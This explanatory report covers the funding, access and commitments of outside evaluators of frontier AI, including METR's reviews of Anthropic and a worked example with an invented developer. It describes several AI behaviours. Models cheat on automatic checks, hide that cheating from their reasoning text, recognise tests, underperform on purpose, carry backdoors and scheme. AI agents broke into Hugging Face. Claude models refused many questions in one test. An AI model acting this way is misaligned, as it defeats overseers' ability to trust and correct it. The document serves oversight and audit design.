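METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so companies can't get around its rule against company money by donating through their staff.

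Because it has this income, METR can do some assessments without a fee. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor investigated, and METR said it took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI still decided whom to invite. METR is also piloting embedded evaluation at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic therefore has one evaluator that it pays and another that brings its own funds. If both examined the same question, outsiders could see whether their findings differed, but a single pair of reports would not show that payment was the reason.

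Donors have their own aims. Someone who gives money out of fear of an AI catastrophe may be more willing to renew an evaluator's grant if the evaluator finds danger. No study has measured such a bias in AI evaluation, and it would at least work against the developers' interests. Donors' aims more clearly affect which subjects evaluators study. METR's plans for its new money include autonomous capabilities, AI systems that speed up the building of better AI, and investigations of incidents. Those are sensible priorities for METR, but a thorough evaluation can also need experts in privacy, mental health and bias, according to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If nobody funds those subjects, donor-funded evaluators will not cover them.

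Donations can also stop. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a whole field. They wrote this in 2025, before METR's latest funding round. That round weakens their point about size for METR, but the point still applies to other organisations.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute in proportion to its investment, for example 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. At that rate, leading companies, which were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, would each have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for evaluators,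 such as a record of red-teaming and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods. It would also move evaluators to a different developer after a set period, provide a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalise companies that retaliate.

They take their model from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a worker, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. These boiler owners had a strong motive for honest inspection because a faulty boiler would destroy their factory. AI developers bear a much smaller share of the harm if a criminal uses their model against a hospital, so they may be less eager for a strict inspector.

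The fund would prevent a developer from dismissing an evaluator over one report, but developers could still influence the fund collectively. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the founders and provide the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choices could leave. Since industry would help define the approved methods, developers could also obtain lenient tests without picking the evaluators. A compulsory levy and a board on which developers held no veto would address most of these problems. The contribution formula would also need work, because a developer that rents its computers may record far less capital expenditure than one that builds data centres.

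A single fund also concentrates the power to choose evaluators. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. If the fund's managers overlook a type of risk, every evaluator they hire may overlook it too. For this reason, donor-funded evaluators could remain useful even if a fund existed.

Developers can evidently afford such contributions. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion, an average of $200 million a year, which is four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind for any company, though the money is for building capacity as well as for assessments. But the industry has no accepted body to receive the money.

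Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know the true risk, so Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural clients for auditors. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious because AI could cause harm across the world at once, while car accidents are local. Insurers can set car premiums from a long record of separate claims, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Developers also have little reason to buy cover for harm that the law doesn't make them pay for, so this model depends on clear liability rules.

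### Public money and licensed verifiers

Governments can employ evaluators directly or contract with outside ones. The UK AI Security Institute employs its own, with £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff according to Brundage and colleagues, who add that its American counterpart has far less. The European AI Office has contracted with METR. In both cases the developer has no say over the evaluator's income, and the public can in principle hold somebody to account for how the money is spent.

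An evaluator funded by a government depends on politics. The government may want its own country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, and it may be a customer of those companies. Its policy can also change faster than an evaluator can recruit and train staff. In September 2026, President Trump praised AI executives for their "self-policing", CNBC reports, and signalled that he would not regulate them. An American evaluator that relied on his administration for its whole budget would be in a weak position, however good its work. Funding fixed by law for several years would help, as would income from more than one government.

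Government would have a smaller role in a market of licensed verifiers. In June 2025, Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. California has since passed two laws on the idea. Verifiers would compete for clients, which should encourage them to develop better and cheaper methods, but developers could also look for the most lenient verifier. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, accepts this and told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep clients happy.

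So much depends on how closely the licensing body inspects the verifiers. Weekly visits did not stop the Chilean testing stations from becoming more lenient once a competitor arrived, and AI verifiers would have more discretion than the stations. If the licensing body assigned verifiers to developers, instead of letting developers choose, verifiers could still compete for licences without competing to please each client.

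### Ties besides income

An evaluator who takes no fee can have other reasons to please a developer, the most straightforward being equity. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they used to work for, and an unfavourable report could lower their value. Selling the shares can take time because many frontier developers are private companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

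Former employees may also be judging decisions that they or their friends made. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later may not want to embarrass it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about payment but not the ties themselves, which METR handles by disclosing them in its reports.

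Free computing is a financial benefit even when no money changes hands. METR makes significant use of free tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors could pay for these tokens, but they would then have less money for other work.

Access is harder to replace, because only the developer can grant it before a model's release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Californian legislator who worked on both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful around developers "because we want them to let us back in". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

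METR's recent record is some evidence against the bleakest view. In March 2026 it described several new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Seven months later, Anthropic widened METR's access. However, a company may well tolerate criticism of flaws it can fix but be less forgiving if an evaluator says it should not release its most profitable model. People outside METR also cannot know whether it left anything unsaid.

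### Keeping evaluators separate when experts are scarce

To guard against these ties, Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of evaluators' financial stakes and affiliations, and a strict boundary between auditing a company and selling it other services. They say the lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer, and other team members should disclose any they hold. The lead auditor might also have to sign the findings by name, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

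Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract in private, so a developer can choose the evaluator that asks for the least access or accepts the most developer control over publication. If every contract had to include the same minimum terms, evaluators could no longer compete by giving these up. A developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient, so standard terms need to be combined with some change in who chooses the evaluator.

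Cooling-off periods would require a developer's employees to wait before auditing it, and its auditors to wait before taking a job there. The first wait keeps people from checking their own work and gives old loyalties time to fade. The second gives auditors less reason to please a developer they might later work for, but it may also deter people from becoming evaluators if it rules out some of the best-paid jobs in their field for a year or two.

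Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI evaluators could meet this limit, and the arithmetic supports them. An evaluator with five developers as its only clients, all paying equally, gets 20 per cent of its income from each. It would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere to bring each below 15 per cent, and more than half to bring each below 10 per cent. Accenture is large enough to meet the limit easily, but its other business with Anthropic is the greater concern. A limit on fees therefore needs to be combined with the rule against selling other services.

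That rule would exclude many capable evaluators. PwC, one of the big accounting firms and an obvious candidate for AI auditing, has an alliance with Anthropic, which the two companies expanded in May (Anthropic, *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Faculty alone had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, though not all of them evaluate models. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding. If strict rules disqualified everyone with recent experience at a developer, some evaluations would go to people who don't know where to look for problems, and others might not happen.

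Brundage and colleagues accept exceptions for this reason, if evaluators justify and prominently disclose them. For instance, where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could handle one narrow technical question as a subcontractor while somebody else led the audit. They admit that the lead auditor might then become a front for the subcontractor, but a named lead who has to sign the findings takes a personal risk by not checking them.

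The scarcity of evaluators is a much weaker argument for letting developers choose and pay them. A fund or a public body could select from the same people, including those at Faculty. It would need some staff who could tell a good evaluator from a poor one, and they are scarce too, but choosing evaluators would take far fewer people than doing the evaluations.

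## What must an evaluator be able to see?

Even an independent evaluator can judge only what the developer lets her see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had no more access to frontier models than an ordinary customer. They sent the model questions or tasks and read its responses. Testing of this kind can answer some safety questions, but others depend on what happens inside the model, how the developer trained it, or what the staff know.

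A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | That the model can do a task, or misbehaves on a particular input | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried |
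| Reasoning text | Whether the model's written reasoning mentions cheating or holding back | Whether the text matches how the model reached its answer |
| Weights and activations | Which inputs are likely to make the model fail, and some of what happens inside it | How the finished product behaves with its filters and tools |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings out a hidden ability | Whether anyone will train the model that way |
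| Training data and records | What the developer rewarded, and whether test questions were in the data | What the model learned as a result |
| Company documents and staff | Whether the company followed its own policy | Anything that nobody wrote down or mentioned |

An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can inspect or fine-tune them. METR evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But the weights don't come with a full record of how DeepSeek trained and tested the models.

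Reasoning text is useful because models often write down what they are doing, including when they cheat. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

### Why queries are not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors cannot audit a system rigorously if they can only query it, which is called black-box access. They want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect the system's weights and activations and fine-tune it, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

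Their first reason is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, where a model behaves normally until the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads) and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 300 billion years. An evaluator with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer. This makes the search for failures much more efficient, though she may still not find the trigger.

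An evaluator who can only query a system also cannot tell which part of it produced a response. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

Test results can mislead too. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Auditors can use records from outside the model to trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it.

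Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their paper shows that deeper access lets auditors use more techniques, but it does not measure how many more faults auditors find with them.

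*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts that some audits need more than queries but defends queries as the necessary minimum. They cost little to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry less security risk. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because the match fails if the developer changes a filter after the test and may fail if the model can tell a test from real use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without any sign of this in its reasoning text. Still, evaluators with deeper access also need queries, since the weights alone do not show how a product behaves once the developer has added instructions, filters and tools.

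### Four levels of assurance

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an auditor's findings without knowing what access she had. Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration and main access | What an audit can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions, reasoning text, a switch for the safety filters, and the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, or any deliberate concealment |
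| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, decision records, and interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the samples, or long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. All models' internals, training data, detailed logs, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
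| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. A limited audit might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a more capable version that staff use with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

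They placed the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first audits to reach it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if much larger investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The table's claims about what each level can detect are expert judgements too, since nobody has yet carried out audits at the top of the scale.

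From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, so access alone is not enough for a high grade. Accenture's work at Anthropic could not qualify for those levels while Anthropic pays for it.

### One claim at each level

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, trains a model to write programs and rewards it when they pass automatic checks. An early version sometimes cheats by writing code that recognises the check and returns the expected answer, and the cheating is explicit in its reasoning text. The final version's reasoning text contains no mention of cheating. Larkfield claims it did not train the model to hide cheating.

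An evaluator who can query a model and read its reasoning text can set it 500 programming tasks and look for cheating. If she finds none, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model cheats detectably on fewer than about 0.6 per cent of such tasks (3 ÷ 500). But she can't tell from this result whether the model has stopped cheating or has become good enough at it to escape her notice.

At AAL-1, she can also ask Larkfield for a written statement about its training. METR did something similar in 2025, when it used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not penalised the model for reasoning text that mentioned deception or cheating. METR reports that Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been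 negligible, and revised parts of its report. So a company can be wrong about its own training, and an evaluator can expose the mistake with a good follow-up question, even without seeing the logs.

At AAL-2, the evaluator would see some of the logs. If Larkfield penalised talk of cheating in two of its 40 training stages, and she examined ten stages at random, she would have about a 56 per cent chance of missing both: (30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39). Interviewing the engineers would improve her chances of finding them. At AAL-3, she could read the logs for every stage, use records of computing power to check that no major run was missing, and search the activations for signs of cheating that do not appear in the text. AAL-4 would add protection against forged logs.

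Complete records could settle only one of the two claims Larkfield is making. They could show whether it penalised honest reasoning text, but not whether the model now hides its cheating. If Larkfield penalised cheating only when it caught the model, the model could learn to cheat less visibly without anyone intending it. METR had this concern about Opus 4, though it classed the issue as minor for its overall verdict. Checking for hidden cheating requires finding out what the model learned, and the methods for doing that are still immature.

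### How METR's access widened

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, and some people took this for an audit. METR replied that it had not audited either model or provided meaningful oversight. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect a release. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in some of the areas that limited the earlier versions.

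By August 2025, Anthropic was sharing much more. It had drafted a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. A small team at METR received the unredacted draft, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample test data and the evidence behind an earlier safety ruling. The team could question staff in a shared chat channel. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to compare their accounts. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

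In a review published about ten weeks after the work began, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, which were marked in the text and mostly concerned training methods. METR judged them reasonable and told readers which ones mattered to its assessment. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, so METR's editorial independence depended partly on Anthropic's restraint.

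In March 2026, METR reviewed the risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. Its next review, in May, was less favourable. METR judged that a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought, for example, that a staff survey cited in the section provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording. Access had not stopped METR from disagreeing in public. However, the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had seen. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, so readers had less help in judging the omissions than in 2025.

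In all these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, METR itself assessed the risk that people could lose control of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to some unpublished information, including how the companies themselves used those models. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, each company received a private report on itself, and METR published one report of over 300 pages on the whole industry.

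This arrangement may make companies more willing to take part, because rivals cannot read their private reports. It also limits contestability, because outsiders can challenge METR's conclusions about the industry but cannot check what it told each company. On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the exercise seems to go beyond AAL-1 because it covered internal models and their use. It probably falls short of AAL-2 unless METR also examined training logs and decision records and interviewed staff across each company.

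### Secrets, security and privacy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Stolen weights would let a criminal run a model without its safeguards, and every evaluator who holds confidential material is another target for thieves. METR had two near-misses in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR then increased its spending on security (METR, 2026).

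Giving evaluators access can also expose trade secrets. METR agreed that the passages Anthropic redacted in 2025 would plausibly have helped competitors. An evaluator who works for several developers could also carry one company's methods to another. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and logs of real use can contain customers' conversations. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

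Technical measures can address much of the concern about theft of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which they say lets evaluators run any analysis that full white-box access would allow, but not copy the weights. If the developer can build such a system securely, fear of theft does not justify limiting evaluators to queries.

Evaluators can also work on company premises, as embedded teams do, or on monitored devices. Both arrangements protect the developer but may let it watch the tests and prepare its next model for them, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that keep each side's confidential material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined that does this on specially protected chips, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use. For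 material too sensitive to share even this way, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to trust the AI's output.

These measures can't make a person forget what she has read, so developers also rely on contracts and on the evaluator's discipline. Confidentiality agreements can make evaluators liable for leaks, and a profession can expel members who mishandle secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions.

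Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of private information. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip. Outsiders therefore depend on METR's published reports to learn what it could and could not see.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that when a developer withholds evidence without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. They cite international and American auditing standards as precedents. If Larkfield refused to show its training logs and gave no good reason, the auditor would report that Larkfield had withheld the logs and count the refusal against its claim, rather than write that she had found no evidence of training to hide cheating.

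## What have developers and evaluators agreed to, and does it bind them?

An auditor needs an agreed view of what a developer should show her before she can hold missing evidence against it. Since 2024, developers and evaluators have each published norms on this, nearly all of them voluntary.

### Why no company wants to go first

Suppose Larkfield has a single rival, Brackwell. Each can choose a strict evaluator, who reads the training logs and publishes what she finds, or a lenient one. If both choose lenient evaluators, each earns 10 (say, in hundreds of millions of dollars). Strict scrutiny costs a company 2 in delays and repairs. If only one company accepts it, it also loses 3 in sales to the rival, which launches sooner. If both accept it, neither takes sales from the other, and each gains 4 because accidents become rarer and customers trust AI more.

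| Profits (Larkfield, Brackwell) | Brackwell accepts strict scrutiny | Brackwell hires a lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield accepts strict scrutiny | 12, 12 | 5, 13 |
| Larkfield hires a lenient evaluator | 13, 5 | 10, 10 |

Larkfield and Brackwell face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more with a lenient evaluator whatever the other does, so both choose one and end up with 10 when each could have had 12.

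A promise to accept scrutiny changes these numbers only if breaking it carries a penalty. An expected penalty above 1 is enough to make each company accept scrutiny if it believes the other will comply. The expected penalty must exceed 5 for a company to accept scrutiny even if its rival does not. It will be small unless somebody is likely to notice the breach.

Customers could provide some of the incentive to accept strict scrutiny. If a strictly examined company gained more than 5 in extra sales, it would accept scrutiny even if its competitors did not. But customers would need to be able to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, so common terms would help even without a penalty.

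Similarly, an evaluator that insists on the right to publish may lose the work to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Koivula and Tlaie note that the signatories also pledged to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation. But the wording on outsiders is loose. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company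 could meet the second commitment by disclosing that it involved none. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, and several signatories missed the deadline without penalty.

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes three jobs for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own evaluation by repeating tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning. For robustness, they apply their own methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff time to the developer's internal work. Assessors doing the third job are closer to consultants than critics, so a company that says only that it used third-party assessors tells readers little about what those assessors did.

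On access, the Forum recommends "providing only the minimum information necessary". Its list of what makes an assessment effective includes rigour, expertise and security, but not a right to publish. It leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. It presents its recommendations as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", so no member can breach them.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Rivals have the skill to test each other and don't need to be paid for it.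 But a company gains if its rival looks bad, and it may also go easy on a rival that is testing its models in return. The models were also already on sale, so neither company risked a delayed launch.

Developers' promises became much more specific in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment and spoke of "employee-like access".

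OpenAI set out principles for third-party assessments the same month. As Reuters summarises them, the developer and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, which OpenAI called "editorial independence", while the developer may protect sensitive information.

A promise to match a rival is a sensible response to the prisoner's dilemma, because a company has less to fear from accepting scrutiny if it expects its rival to accept it too. But each company must be able to see what the other has done, and "employee-like access" is too vague to compare because employees differ a great deal in what they can see.

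The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed it at a meeting with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord covers more companies than the two chief executives' pledges, but its auditing commitment requires less of them, because a company could satisfy it with an auditor who had narrow access and published nothing.

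OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November and said that these "support our commitments under the White House Accord" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they did not meet Altman's stronger pledge, which OpenAI had not mentioned. A company that has made several overlapping promises can choose to be judged by the easiest one.

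| Promise | Who made it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but checking that a company follows it usually takes inside access | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum report, 2025 | The developers' industry body | Nobody, as it only describes practices | Nothing |
| Cross-testing, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other, and readers of the published results | The other company can stop taking part |
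| Pledges on embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Amodei and Altman | The evaluators, if they may describe their access | Criticism, or the rival drops its own pledge |
| Principles for assessments, September 2026 | OpenAI | The assessors, on the same condition | Criticism, or assessors decline the work |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | An overseer whom Trump said he would name | No legal penalty |

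*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) is the source for the overseer named in the table's last row. The law can give some public statements more force. A company that misleads its customers about its testing may break consumer protection law, and California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. For most entries in the table, though, the only sanction is a loss of reputation.

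### What evaluators ask for

The evaluators' main standard, AEF-1, applies to one evaluation at a time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues wrote it, and its first version dates from December 2025. Its conditions, as Adan and colleagues and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describe them, cover the following:

- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can examine its internals.
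- **Computing power.** She has enough to explore and to repeat tests.
- **Time.** She has long enough to be thorough, which often means at least 20 business days.
- **Autonomy.** She decides the scope and methods and how to present the results.
- **Control.** The developer has no "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest.** She discloses those that could bear on the evaluation.
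- **Methods.** She explains how she carried out the work.

The AEF-1 standard, which Transluce, METR and SecureBio have all used, comes with a checklist. Evaluators answer its questions about themselves, so the standard works by disclosure. Filling in the checklist did not get SecureBio more time with OpenAI's Astra model, but it let outsiders see how little time SecureBio had. A developer can avoid such disclosures by hiring an evaluator that doesn't use the standard.

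Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the AI Evaluator Forum's ties to the industry, argues that AEF-1 is also full of loopholes. Its checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone negotiating for a job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the checklist answer was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

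Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, so METR appears to have revealed the talks anyway. AEF-1 also has a general clause on potential conflicts that seems broad enough to cover the talks. The fault is mainly in the checklist, and adding a question about recent work and job offers would fix it.

The control condition has another gap. It covers only the developer under evaluation, so a rival developer could control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Some evaluators have stricter rules of their own. Apollo Research, for example, takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in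 the organisation it is evaluating. No conflict-of-interest rule covers an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

For embedded evaluators, the main statement is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that came out on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 200 people eventually signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. As well as independence from the developer, the signatories ask for:

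- several evaluation organisations in each company, with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff
- openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation, and direct communication with the company's board
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when findings are unflattering
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

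The signatories signed in a personal capacity. They include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, but their signatures do not oblige either organisation to turn down worse terms. If all the leading evaluators refused such terms, developers would find it much harder to dictate them. Like the developers, each evaluator may be reluctant to act alone.

Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September. The principles centre on claims, which the evaluator assesses before reporting publicly. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo is examining the claim that training did not give a model incentives to subvert its developers' intentions. Readers then know what the evaluator was trying to establish, which makes the verdict easier to challenge. However, if the developer chooses the claims, it could pick ones it expects to pass and leave out the most worrying risk. Apollo partly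 answered this concern the next day by publishing four claims about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Apollo thinks every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) must include these claims.

### Where the two sides differ

OpenAI's principles and the letter both call for disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, let evaluators control their findings, and allow redactions. Developers and evaluators disagree mostly about how much the public may read and how much evaluators may see.

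Amodei's pledge covered key findings, while the letter calls for the release of "findings and evidence". Suppose an evaluator at Larkfield concludes that the company's training taught its model to hide cheating. If she may publish only that conclusion, Larkfield can deny it and outsiders cannot judge who is right. Publishing extracts from the training logs as well would let other experts check her reasoning, but it might show Larkfield's rivals how the company trains its models. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to know to judge a model's risk.

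The letter's signatories would limit redaction to a fixed list of interests (intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety) and put a time limit on the process. These limits would prevent a developer from delaying a report indefinitely or cutting a passage because it is embarrassing. But the letter names nobody to decide whether a passage contains a trade secret. Unless somebody neutral decides, the developer may win the dispute simply because it can end its relationship with the evaluator.

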